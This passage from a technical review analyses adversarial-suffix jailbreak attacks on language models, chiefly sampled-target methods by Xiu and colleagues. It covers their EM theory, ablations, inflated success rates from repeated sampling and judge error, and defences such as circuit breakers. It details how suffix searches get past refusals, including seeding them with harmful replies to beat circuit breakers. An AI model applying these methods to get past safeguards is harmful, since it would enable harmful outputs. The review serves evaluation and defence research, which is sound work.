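The theory also indicates how much a round can achieve. If a suffix could give the model any distribution of replies at all, the best M-step would make the new probabilities equal to $\rho_t$. The expected score would then become

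$$V_{t+1} = \sum_y \rho_t(y) R(y) = V_t + \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{V_t}$$

where $\text{Var}(R)$ is the variance of the scores among the model's current replies. Suppose a judge gives a limerick 1, an empty "Sure" 0.5 and a refusal 0.1. Without a suffix, the limerick model's expected score is 0.15. One ideal round would raise it to 0.33, with limericks making up 13% of replies instead of 2%. If every reply had the same score, the variance would be zero and the round would achieve nothing, because the search would have no reason to prefer one reply to another.

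A real suffix can't produce every possible distribution, so actual gains are smaller. Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression reaches the best possible solution, but only when no such restriction applies. In general, EM is only guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be far from the best suffix.

### Which conditions the attack breaks

The guarantee holds only if the weights follow the exact E-step, the likelihoods are computed on whole replies, and the M-step does not lower the bound. The Dynamic Target Attack keeps one reply, cuts it to its opening, and takes only a few inner steps. The first two changes break the guarantee, but taking few steps does not.

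Putting all the weight on a single target $r^{*}$ still gives a lower bound, $\log V(s) \ge \log \big(p_s(r^{*}) R(r^{*})\big)$. But this bound is usually far below the current value of $\log V$, because one long reply contributes only a tiny part of the total, so the search can raise the bound a lot while the expected score falls.

Suppose a model writes an ordinary limerick, which scores 0.8, with probability 0.04 and a polished one, which scores 0.9, with probability 0.001. Its other replies all score 0. If a batch contains both limericks, the search targets the polished one. A suffix that doubles the polished limerick's probability to 0.002 but cuts the ordinary one's to 0.005 would then look like progress, even though it lowers the expected score from 0.033 to 0.006. The E-step would give the ordinary limerick 97% of the weight, so the M-step would reject this suffix.

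The damage depends on how the judge scores. If it gives only 0 or 1 and the search picks at random among the replies with a 1, the target is a fair draw from the E-step weights. One draw is noisy, but replies the model writes more often are more likely to be drawn. Geisler and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge came close to binary scoring, with most scores near 0 or 1. With finer scores, the search always picks the highest-scoring reply, however common or rare it is.

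Singh and colleagues interpret a training method called reward-ranked fine-tuning, which keeps only the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, as a form of EM. That method trains on many prompts at once, so the oddities of one reply have little influence. They have more influence in the attack, where one reply is the target for an entire round. Xu keeps all the sampled replies and weights each one by its score.

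Cutting the target to its opening brings back a problem with fixed targets. The search can make the opening more likely while the text that follows it becomes less harmful. This is less likely with a 20-token opening than with "Sure, here is", but it can still happen.

Taking only a few inner steps is consistent with the theory, because the M-step only has to improve the bound, not maximise it. But the optimiser doesn't check that the bound has improved. It adjusts a continuous suffix, which may do worse once decoded into text, and it may give up some likelihood for fluency.

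Taking few steps even has an advantage. With exact weights, the gradient at the beginning of an M-step is

$$\nabla \sum_y \rho_t(y) \log p_s(y)\, \Big|_{s = s_t} = \frac{\nabla V(s_t)}{V(s_t)} = \nabla \log V(s_t)$$

The first inner step therefore follows the direction in which the expected score rises fastest, which REINFORCE also estimates. As the suffix moves away from $s_t$, the weights become outdated and the inner steps no longer follow that direction. New samples correct this, but they take time to generate. Singh and colleagues give that time as the reason to reuse one set of samples for many training steps.

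The attack also samples its targets at a temperature of 2.0 but tests at 0.7, so the targets come from a different distribution than the one it needs to improve. EM is best seen here as an explanation of why the approach can work, and how well it works has to be measured in experiments.

### More rounds or more inner steps

In the January 2026 version, Xiu and colleagues tested how often to change targets. They attacked Llama 3 8B with a fixed total of 200 inner steps and divided these into rounds in different ways. The last column follows from drawing 30 candidate replies per round:

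| Rounds | Inner steps per round | Success | Candidates drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 34% | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 85% | 300 |
| 20 | 10 | 92% | 600 |
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 6,000 |

All four settings use sampled targets, so the experiment tests the benefit of resampling the target, not the benefit of using sampled targets at all. Using a single target for 200 steps worked poorly. Much of the improvement came with the increase to ten rounds, and success was highest when the target was resampled at every step.

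In theory, we would expect this if feedback works. When each target is used for only one step, features unique to one reply have little effect, while the effects of features that recur across batches add up. But after 200 steps towards the same 20 tokens, the suffix may fit little besides those exact words.

However, more rounds also produce more candidates, which improves the targets even without feedback. Suppose a search succeeded whenever it drew at least one harmful candidate, and every request had the same $p$. A success rate of 34% with 30 candidates would then imply a $p$ of about 0.014. With 300 candidates, the same $p$ would give a success rate of 98%, more than the 85% that Xiu and colleagues observed. This calculation is too simple to describe the real search, but it shows that extra candidates could account for the whole improvement.

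Chance successes from repeated testing are a less likely explanation for the differences between rows, because the January version tests the suffix after every inner step, allowing up to 200 test replies in each setting. However, the last setting can require 200 times as many candidate replies and judgements of them as the first.

Two control experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would draw all 6,000 candidates with the starting suffix and follow the best one for 200 steps, to show the effect of having more candidates to choose from. The second would draw the same 6,000 at the start but switch to a different one at every step, to show what changing targets adds. If drawing new samples during the search still did better than both, the feedback itself would be the likely reason.

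### What happens during a search

Xiu and colleagues published two searches by the later version against Llama 3 8B, one for a request about illegal drugs and one for a request about theft. The table gives their descriptions of the target in each published round and the test reply that followed. Xiu and colleagues did not include rounds 3 to 5.

| Round | Drugs: target | Drugs: reply | Theft: target | Theft: reply |
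|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Harmful framing | Refusal |
| 2 | Refusal | Borderline | Harmful but fragmented | Refusal with alternatives |
| 6 | Polite refusal | Appears to comply | Some practical hints | Degenerate text |
| 7 | Borderline | Refusal | Explicitly harmful | Harmful |
| 8 | Harmful | Harmful | | |

In the drugs search, the first targets were refusals. The model seemed ready to comply by round 6, refused again in round 7 and gave a harmful reply in round 8. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the suffix gradually moved the model's replies towards harmful ones, until the search had a harmful target that it could not have reached in round 1.

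The theft search fits that account less well. It had a harmful target from the first round and still needed seven rounds, so finding a target was evidently not the main obstacle. The early targets may have been too garbled to be useful, or the search may have needed that many rounds to find a suffix that overcame the refusal.

The return to refusal in round 7 of the drugs search is also hard to interpret. Each entry describes a single reply sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If the suffix was already producing harmful replies half the time, any round had an even chance of producing a refusal. The apparent progress in round 2 could also be chance, since a search that raises the likelihood of a refusal has no obvious reason to make the model more compliant, though the separate penalty on refusal phrases might have helped do so. Sampling several replies per round would have shown whether $p$ was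 rising.

Geisler and colleagues give a clearer example, chosen at random, also against Llama 3 8B. Their search samples only one random reply per step. The first harmful sample came at step 7, and the search stored it as a target. At step 17, the model's most likely reply also became harmful, and later random replies scored higher on average.

The harmful reply at step 7 may have been partly luck. With $p$ fixed at 0.02, seven single draws would include at least one harmful reply 13% of the time, and with $p$ at 0.10, 52% of the time. The change at step 17 is better evidence, because the most likely reply doesn't depend on a random draw, so the model's output probabilities must have shifted. A single run can't show that the stored reply caused the shift, but the ablation in the previous section supports that interpretation, since success rose from 34% to 56% when the search could store a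 harmful reply.

The searches protect their progress in different ways. Once the most likely reply is harmful, Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG accepts a new suffix only if the most likely reply is still harmful. After 100 steps without improvement, their version of PGD either returns to an earlier solution or, half the time, switches to a promising suffix from another request. The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack saves its best suffix but continues from the latest one, so a bad round can still set the search back.

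### How a moving target can fail

The best-documented failure occurs when the search has no harmful reply to start from. To avoid this, Geisler and colleagues begin with a hand-written opening, but they can also use a harmful reply from an earlier successful attack, even one on a different model.

The larger batches of the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack help only if $p$, the chance that a sampled reply is harmful, is not too small. If $p$ is 0.02, batches of 30, 60 and 100 together have a 98% chance of containing a harmful reply, but if $p$ is 0.0001, the chance is only 2%. When no reply passes the harmfulness threshold, the published procedure samples again without changing the suffix, so the search gets no feedback and progresses only if a later sample happens to pass. The January version would use a refusal as its target, so it at least changes the suffix, though not necessarily in a useful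 direction.

A search may also narrow to one kind of reply. Suppose the model can write limericks about a cat's appetite or its laziness, and the judge scores both kinds equally. If the first target is about appetite and the round makes appetite limericks eight times as common as laziness ones, the next target will be about appetite eight times out of nine. Each further round strengthens the preference. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) describes the end point for reward-weighted regression, where all the probability falls on one sequence of actions with the highest reward.

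Lock-in during these attacks is an inference from that theory. It would matter little to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, unless the favoured kind of reply stopped improving before it became harmful enough. It would matter more to a developer who wants to know all the ways a model can fail. Sampling at a high temperature should delay lock-in, because less common replies keep appearing.

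Noise in the judge's scores can mislead the search, because picking the highest of many scores tends to pick one that is too high. If 30 refusals should all score 0.1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will score about 0.3 on average. The search would then use a round on a refusal that is no more useful than the rest. The published examples document only the other kind of noise, the garbled targets described in the third section.

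Training models on their own successes raises a similar problem, because some successes are lucky guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models, changed the usual procedure so that the models would not learn from such guesses. It first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then picks the best example of such a sequence. An attack could similarly favor a type of reply that scores well several times in a batch over a single reply with a high score.

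Geisler and colleagues already take some precautions against noise. They leave the random reply out when choosing between candidate suffixes, because one unlikely reply could mislead the search. They always store the most harmful reply so far, up to a score of 0.75. Above that, they favour replies that are longer or more likely under the model, so small differences between high scores no longer decide the target.

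Finally, a search can drift towards whatever the judge scores highly. The EM argument concerns the expected judge score, so even a perfect search would produce more of the replies that the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose that 1% of the model's replies are real limericks, and 3% are other texts that the judge mistakes for limericks and scores just as highly. The first target then has a 75% chance of being one of those other texts, and the round will make such texts more common in the next batch. A fixed target can't drift like this, because the judge has no influence on it.

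With both approaches, the measured success rate depends on the judge. The previous section gave Geisler and colleagues' figures for PGD. In one test of the January version, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests according to the judge that had selected the targets, but on only 44% according to a second judge. This gap may have grown from round to round, or the second judge may simply be stricter. Scoring the test replies from every round with both judges would settle this, because drift would make their verdicts diverge as the search went on.

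## How much of the reported success comes from the sampled targets?

Sampled targets probably make the search more successful, but the headline figures overstate how much. Both versions of the attack test many replies per request and need only one to succeed, and the later version also uses its own definition of success. The January version's ablations suggest that frequent target changes matter a good deal and that picking the most harmful reply adds little.

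### The headline results

Xiu and colleagues ran the January 2026 version on five models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. It succeeded on an average of 82.4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 67.8% for a "simple adaptive attack" that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024. That attack uses a fixed target: it puts the request into a hand-written template and adjusts a suffix by random search to make the reply start with "Sure".

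This lead depends on the judge and the benchmark. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the HarmBench results, the simple adaptive attack came out slightly ahead, by 87.8% to 86.0%. On AdvBench, sampled targets averaged about 89%, and two methods that choose their targets in advance did at least as well, with averages of about 89% for AdvPrefix and 94% for the simple adaptive attack. It is also unclear which requests the HarmBench figures come from, because the paper's HarmBench link leads to data from another benchmark, JailbreakBench.

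The later version compares itself only with gradient-based attacks, which leaves out the simple adaptive attack. The table shows success rates on AdvBench and the total time for the test set on Llama 3 8B. The averages cover Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral:

| Method | Llama 3 | Average of four models | Hours on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 27.5% | 16.1 |
| I-GCG (Jia and colleagues' improved GCG) | 15% | 53.3% | 14.7 |
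| COLD-Attack | 35% | 47.0% | 1.7 |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 29.0% | 23.2 |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 98.8% | 3.7 |

In a separate test on 40 open models, the later version succeeded on every request, after 13.68 rounds on average.

### Does it matter which reply the search picks?

Xiu and colleagues tested whether the January version needs 30 replies per round by cutting the number to one. This left only one possible target per round, but the search still succeeded on 90% of requests. In another test, they lowered the sampling temperature from 2.0 to 0.1, and the search succeeded on 88%. In their other tests on Llama 3, it succeeded on between 92% and 94% with the usual settings.

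The result at temperature 0.1 is more surprising. At that setting, a model nearly always gives its most likely reply, so the 30 samples are close to identical. The limerick model would refuse in all but about one of every three billion replies, and each round of its search would make a refusal more likely until the suffix changed the model's default answer. A real model's default answer may change sooner, since even a poorly chosen suffix sometimes gets past a refusal. Still, the search can't have depended on finding a rare harmful reply in each batch.

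Choosing the most harmful of 30 varied replies therefore seems to add at most a few percentage points to the success rate, and even that may be due to chance. If each rate comes from 100 requests, a rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. In the target-length test, success was 80% with 140-token targets, but 88% with 180 tokens and 89% with 256. The dip at 140 tokens, attributed in the third section to the difficulty of reaching long targets, may well be noise too.

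Changing the target seems to matter more. In the January test described in the previous section, a search that chose one target from 30 candidates and kept it for all 200 inner steps succeeded on 34% of requests. The one-sample search, run for the usual 20 rounds, drew only 20 candidates in total but succeeded on 90%. This is evidence against the idea that extra rounds help only by supplying more candidates.

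The sampled targets may help by adding variety to the search rather than by leading the model step by step towards a harmful answer. A search that keeps one target may settle on one suffix and then test near-copies of it. New targets keep pushing the suffix in new directions, so the same number of tests covers more varied prompts. If this is why they help, almost any changing target might provide the same benefit.

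In these ablations, the same judge, GPTFuzzer, selected the targets and graded the results. This makes the absolute success rates less certain, but it can't easily explain the gap between 34% and 90%, because GPTFuzzer graded both searches.

### Counting the best of many replies

An attack that tests a prompt many times can have a high reported success rate even if the prompt rarely works. If each test reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the 200 tests that the January version allows give an 87% chance of at least one harmful reply.

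Other attacks count very different numbers of replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compiled typical figures for earlier methods, and the last three rows follow from the procedures of Xiu and colleagues:

| Attack | Replies that can count as a success |
|---|---|
| GCG and REINFORCE | 1 |
| FLRT | 200 |
| Simple adaptive attack | up to 10,000 |
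| Dynamic Target Attack | up to 200 |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, against other methods | up to 30 |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, 40-model test | no limit |

The simple adaptive attack's 94% on AdvBench benefits from repeated testing too, so it doesn't show that a fixed target is better.

Repeated sampling can be an attack by itself. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, samples a reply to each variant and stops when one is harmful. It found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law, but because one harmful reply counts as success, the success rate can't fall as the number of attempts grows.

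Even an unchanged request can often succeed if it is sent many times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods, the simple adaptive attack, reached 88%, although with a different judge. The comparison makes resampling look more effective than it is, because many of the requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and in the earlier study 31% of the requests succeeded at the first attempt.

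Beyer and colleagues used requests that are more clearly harmful, 100 from HarmBench, and the StrongREJECT judge. Their results for plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0 were:

| Replies per request | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 71% |

Resampling therefore explains part of the success of such attacks, but probably not how quickly the later version succeeds on this model. Xiu and colleagues needed an average of 1.59 rounds per request on it, and never more than six, with one test reply per round. A plain request would rarely succeed that fast by Beyer and colleagues' standard. On ten of the 40 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B, the median was one round, so at least half of the requests succeeded with the first target, before the search had resampled anything. Many tests or feedback between rounds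 can't explain those successes. Either the first few inner steps are very effective, or the later version's score is easier to satisfy.

Repeated testing matters more for the hardest requests. The longest search against MiMo-7B-RL took 926 rounds. Over that many rounds, even a constant 0.5% chance per round would produce at least one success 99% of the time. With no limit on rounds, any request with a stable chance above zero eventually succeeds, so a 100% success rate shows little except that the researchers kept trying. Xiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They measure difficulty by the number of rounds and argue that a cap would make hard requests look safe. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request took more than 30 rounds. That is a good reason to keep searching for a weakness, but uncapped success rates can't be compared with capped ones.

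When comparing their attack with other methods, Xiu and colleagues limited every attack to 300 iterations and counted the best test reply each produced. This is only fair if every method gets the same number of test replies, and they don't list that number for the other attacks. Fixed-target searches usually test a single reply at the end. The GCG variant of their own attack tests many more, because each batch of candidate targets also counts as a test of the current suffix. With 30 or more replies per round, 30 rounds give it at least 900 chances to succeed.

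### When the judge makes mistakes

Each test is also another chance for the judge to be wrong. If a judge counts 2% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent, there is a 45% chance that it will count at least one of 30 harmless replies as a success. With no limit on rounds, the measured success rate would approach 100% even for a model that never gave a harmful reply.

Such errors are common. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 replies that StrongREJECT had counted as harmful. The reviewers agreed with 59% of the verdicts when the attack had sampled only the model's most likely reply, and with 54% when it had sampled many replies and StrongREJECT had counted only one as harmful. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 with 50 replies only from 65% to 62%, because most successful attacks had several replies counted as harmful, and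 these were unlikely to all be misjudged.

That reassurance does not apply to a search that stops at the first passing reply, since its result depends on one verdict. The correction also assumes that errors are independent. A suffix that leads the model to the same harmless but misleading answer each time could produce many false successes.

Errors can also differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$ will on average report a success rate of

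$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

when the true rate is $\alpha$. In their example, two models both give harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. The same can happen with two attacks if one produces more of the replies that confuse the judge.

### What the later version counts as success

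Xiu and colleagues replaced the usual harmfulness classifiers because these can pass a refusal that mentions something harmful, or an affirmative opening with nothing after it. Some invented marks show how their replacement, the weighted score from the third section with its pass mark of 0.6, treats different replies:

| Reply | Harmfulness | Relevance | Usefulness | Compliance | Coherence | Score |
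|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty "Sure" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Harmless but helpful answer | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Mild version of what was requested | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Harmful answer to another request | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Full harmful answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The score rejects the empty opening, but the harmful answer to another request passes easily. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support Xiu and colleagues' claims that a reply needs high marks on all five qualities at once and that the score filters out harmful text on the wrong topic. Their printed code for the test mentions a gate, but this appears to concern empty or repetitive text. After that, the code only checks whether the score reaches 0.6, with no separate minimum for harmfulness.

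It is unclear how often harmless replies pass. Xiu and colleagues report that the successful replies had high average marks for harmfulness, relevance and usefulness in every model family, which suggests that most weren't harmless. They also checked some replies by hand and found the score consistent with their own judgement, but they don't say how many they checked or how often they agreed with the score.

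Xiu and colleagues say that grading every method with GPT-4o favours none of them. But as the fourth section noted, only their attack also optimises for GPT-4o's scores. The January version handled its headline results better, because GPTFuzzer chose the targets and a different model, GPT-4, gave the main verdict.

That version also shows how much the selecting judge can matter. The previous section mentioned a test in which Llama Guard chose the targets. The full results, in percent, are:

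| Tested model | Selecting judge | GPTFuzzer verdict | GPT-4 verdict | Llama Guard verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GPTFuzzer | 92 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard | 44 | 88 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 | GPTFuzzer | 81 | 59 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Llama Guard | 33 | 43 | 81 |

On Llama 3, the attack did well by all three judges when GPTFuzzer chose the targets, so overfitting to GPTFuzzer can't explain that result. On Qwen2.5, GPT-4 accepted far fewer replies than GPTFuzzer did. Xiu and colleagues chose GPTFuzzer because it is a smaller model and its verdicts agreed better with those of the other judges. That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o in the later version behaves more like GPTFuzzer or like Llama Guard. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate model to select the best of many replies lowered success only modestly. But their selector had the same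 kind of training as the judge, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes.

### Has the suffix changed the request?

The later version's suffixes averaged only 3.16 tokens on Llama 3. Some read like an ordinary continuation of the request and can change its meaning. If someone asks the limerick model for "a limerick about a cat" and the suffix adds "in free verse", the model may write a harmless poem without rhymes. A judge given only the original request and the poem could still rate the poem as relevant and useful.

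In one published example, the request was for a program to break into a computer network. The target sampled from Llama 3 was a toy program that only simulated an attack, and the final reply was also a simulation. The reply may have counted as a success because it was on topic, coherent and willing, although it gave much less than the request asked for. One example can't show how common this is, and in other examples the model clearly did what it should have refused.

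Xiu and colleagues see the short suffixes as a strength because, they argue, such a suffix works through its meaning, which helps it survive rewording. But a suffix that works through its meaning can also soften the request. Judging each reply a second time against the full prompt, including the suffix, would help show which replies answer the original request and which answer an easier one.

### Why did AdvPrefix fall from 93% to 25%?

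AdvPrefix succeeded on 93% of requests against Llama 3 in the January paper and 25% in the later one. Its developers, Zhu and colleagues, reported 54.6% with a 20-token suffix, but they scored only the model's most likely reply, with a stricter judge.

The settings explain some of this. In January, Xiu and colleagues kept up to 40 openings per request. Later, they kept four, reported the best, and cut the search from its usual 1,000 steps to 300. They chose 300 to give every method the same budget as their own attack, which usually finishes within 30 rounds of ten steps. An equal budget is defensible, but this one stops slower methods before they finish.

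AdvPrefix did worse than GCG with its usual target, which succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that AdvPrefix did better. The shorter search can't easily explain the worse result, because both methods ran for 300 steps with 512 candidates per step. Either the new openings need a longer search than the usual target does, or something in the implementation or scoring lowered their success rate.

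Other baselines changed too. In January, GCG ran for 1,000 steps and tried 16 suffixes per step, or 16,000 in all, compared with 256,000 at its usual 500 steps of 512 suffixes each. COLD-Attack ran for 2,000 iterations in January and 300 later, and Xiu and colleagues compressed its noise schedule to fit the shorter run. COLD-Attack is the closest comparison because the later attack uses the same kind of optimiser by default, but the two differ in targets, suffix lengths and testing.

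Large differences between papers are not unusual. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that chance in the search contributes to the spread. A weak baseline therefore doesn't prove that anyone configured it unfairly, but outperforming one is poor evidence of a new attack's advantage.

Lack of computation does not seem to explain GCG's low rate. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as sampling 90 replies of 256 tokens, so GCG's 300 steps would equal about 27,000 replies. The later version samples between 900 and about 5,700 candidates over 30 rounds, depending on how many rounds need the larger batches. Its inner steps and GPT-4o's judging require further computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting both the tested model's and the judge's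 computation at each step, which would make such comparisons more complete. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) similarly discounts a success according to the number of steps it took.

### Independent evidence on optimisation and sampling

The published figures for both versions come from Xiu and colleagues. The nearest outside evidence concerns related methods. Beyer and colleagues treated an attack as a fixed compute budget split between improving the prompt and sampling replies. They ran five existing attacks on four models, stored the prompt from every step and sampled many replies to each. This let them work out how different splits would have performed.

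Existing attacks sampled far too little, given how little computation sampling took. Stopping the optimisation early and sampling 100 to 200 replies matched an attack's usual result with the least computation, reducing it by a factor of up to 100. With the same amount of computation, more sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points. It made little difference whether the samples were taken at the end of the search or throughout it.

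The study also tested REINFORCE, which uses the model's own scored replies to guide the search. On Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE raised the share of requests that succeeded from ordinary GCG's 32% to 37% with one sampled reply, and from 65% to 68% with 50. On Gemma 3 1B the gains were larger, from 25% to 37% and from 73% to 84%. Guiding the search with the model's own replies therefore helped, but on Llama 3.1 it helped much less than taking more samples did. Each REINFORCE step also took about four times as much computation as a GCG step. The study is not fully independent, since it shares an author, Stephan Günnemann, with the paper that introduced REINFORCE.

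With GCG, refusals became rarer as the search went on, but the replies that weren't refusals hardly became more harmful on most models. Beyer and colleagues expected REINFORCE to be different because it rewards harmfulness directly, but its results followed the same pattern. To check whether the original judge had caused this, they repeated the test with StrongREJECT guiding the search and got similar results. They couldn't explain the pattern, but it agrees with the January ablations, in which choosing the most harmful reply made little difference.

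Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective with no target text. It changes the suffix to make the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, so that repeated sampling produces many kinds of reply. On Llama 3.1, they compared it with the usual affirmative target:

| GCG steps | Replies per request | Affirmative target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 46% | 64% |
| 250 | 1 | 37% | 29% |
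| 250 | 50 | 79% | 84% |

The affirmative target worked better when only one reply counted, but searching for variety worked at least as well when 50 did. Much of the success of an attack that tests many replies may therefore come from how varied they are. Changing the target, as Xiu and colleagues do, could make replies more varied, but they didn't compare it with a search for variety alone.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

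A fair test would change one feature at a time. Every arm would get the same requests, the same 200 test replies and, except in the first arm, the same suffix length. Arms 3 to 6 would also share one optimiser and 200 inner steps. The arms would be:

1. the plain request;
2. the request with a new random suffix for each test;
3. a suffix optimised towards one fixed harmful opening;
4. a suffix optimised towards harmful openings from another model, which change every ten steps;
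5. a suffix optimised towards one of the tested model's current replies, drawn at random every ten steps;
6. a suffix optimised towards the most harmful of 30 current replies, again chosen every ten steps.

Comparing arms 1 and 2 would show what varied prompts achieve without optimisation. Comparing arms 3 and 4 would measure the benefit of changing the target. Comparing arm 6 with arm 4 would show whether harmful targets work better when they come from the tested model, and comparing it with arm 5 would show what choosing targets by harmfulness adds. Searches would continue after the first success, so each arm would use its full number of tests.

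A judge not used to choose targets would grade the replies, and people would check a sample from each arm. The researchers would fix each final suffix without using this judge to pick it, then draw 100 new replies at a temperature of 0.7. This would measure how reliably the suffix works, which scoring only the best of many replies does not.

The same stored replies would give the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. If $k$ of $M$ replies are harmful, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one is

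$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If two of 100 replies are harmful, the chance of drawing at least one harmful reply from those 100 is 2% with one attempt and 51% with 30. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this kind of count but warns that it describes an attacker's chances only if the replies are genuinely different attempts. It recommends reporting how many are distinct.

The test would need more requests than the published ablations seem to have used. If the arms were independent, each would need about 200 requests to detect a difference between 80% and 90% success four times out of five at the 5% significance level. Using the same requests in every arm should reduce that number, and AdvBench has more than enough requests.

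## How do different models and defences hold up?

The later version of the attack succeeded on every request to all 40 open models, but the number of rounds it needed roughly indicates how well protected each model is. Defences are harder to judge because the results depend heavily on the attack. One defended version of Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 2% of requests under one search and 48% under another.

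### Search cost across 40 open models

Xiu and colleagues recorded the average number of rounds per request. Each round samples at least 30 candidate replies, which gives the minimum in the last column:

| Model | Average rounds | Candidate replies, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.59 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5, smallest | 1.95 | 59 |
| MiMo-7B before reinforcement learning | 5.33 | 160 |
| Average of all 40 models | 13.68 | 410 |
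| MiMo-7B after reinforcement learning | 16.90 | 507 |
| Qwen2.5, largest | 55.61 | 1,668 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.96 | 1,949 |

The search took about 41 times as many rounds on gpt-oss-20b as on Llama 3.1 8B. In some families, larger models seem harder to attack. Xiu and colleagues describe Qwen2.5 as the only family in which difficulty rises steadily with size, although their figures show the same pattern for IBM's Granite models. In other families, a larger model was sometimes no harder to attack than a smaller one.

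The two MiMo models are the same size, and the average number of rounds tripled to 16.9 after reinforcement learning. But one request to the later model took 926 rounds, and the median was only 2. If the test used 100 requests, as the January tests did, that request alone added 9.3 rounds to the average, and the other 99 averaged 7.7. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made a few requests much harder without changing the rest much.

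### Is cost a better measure than success?

When every attack eventually succeeds, developers can still compare models by the number of rounds the attacks take, which also roughly indicates how much effort an attacker would need. The average can mislead, though. Suppose every request to one model takes 50 rounds, while for another model 95 requests in 100 take two rounds and the other five take 962. Both average 50 rounds, but an attacker who gives up after 30 never succeeds against the first model and succeeds on 95% of requests to the second.

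Publishing the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded after each number of rounds would be more informative. Readers could then see how often the attack succeeds within a given budget and how many rounds it needs to reach a given success rate.

The judge's mistakes also limit how many rounds the search can appear to need. If a judge wrongly marked 1.5% of harmless test replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, the search would appear to succeed after about 65 rounds on average even against a model that never gave a harmful answer. That is close to the figure for gpt-oss-20b. At least one of the published successes on that model was real, but a search that relies on a fallible judge can't measure how much more robust than this a model might be.

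The effort needed to break a model can also differ between attacks. Llama 3 8B was among the harder models for GCG in the tests by Geisler and colleagues, but the later sampled-target attack needed a median of only one round on it.

### Circuit breakers and weak attacks

Circuit breaking, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output. The training changes the internal activity that normally goes with harmful text, so the model produces something incoherent instead. The defence can therefore interrupt an answer that has already started.

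Geisler and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without this defence. They kept the GCG setup and the 200 HarmBench requests from their main tests, and changed only what the search optimised. The success rates, in percent, were:

| What the search optimised | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fixed target | 35 | 2 |
| AdvPrefix opening | 70 | 14 |
| Weighted replies (REINFORCE), usual opening as seed | 73 | 23 |
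| Weighted replies (REINFORCE), AdvPrefix opening as seed | 81 | 48 |

Circuit breakers appear to cut the attack success rate by 94% when the search uses the usual target, but they cut it by only 41% against the strongest search. A developer who tested only the usual target would greatly overestimate how much the defence helps.

The 14% for AdvPrefix may be too low, because Geisler and colleagues reused the openings chosen for the ordinary model instead of selecting new ones for the defended model.

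In another test, they used harmful replies from successful attacks on the ordinary model as seeds, and 50% of attacks on the defended model succeeded. They left out requests for which they had no such reply, so their headline comparison of 2% with 50% uses two different sets of requests. The 48% result covers all 200 requests and supports nearly the same conclusion.

A search may fail because the model is robust or because the search targeted the wrong reply. A success rate is therefore a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is. Using the usual target, "Sure, here is", makes this problem worse. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to block that reply first, since so many attacks rely on it, and that would leave other harmful replies within reach. Even the 48% success rate may understate the model's vulnerability, because the researchers had little computing time and did not tune their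 attack for this model.

However, the replies may be less useful than the success rate suggests. The defended model often began to stutter late in its replies, and the HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is poor.

### Changing or filtering the prompt

Simpler defences act on the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Paraphrasing uses another model to reword the prompt, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to its characters. Both are meant to break suffixes that depend on exact tokens. A perplexity filter rejects prompts that contain very improbable text.

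Xiu and colleagues tested these defences on AdvBench requests. The January tests used Llama 3 8B:

| Defence | COLD-Attack, January | Dynamic Target Attack, January | Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 98% | |
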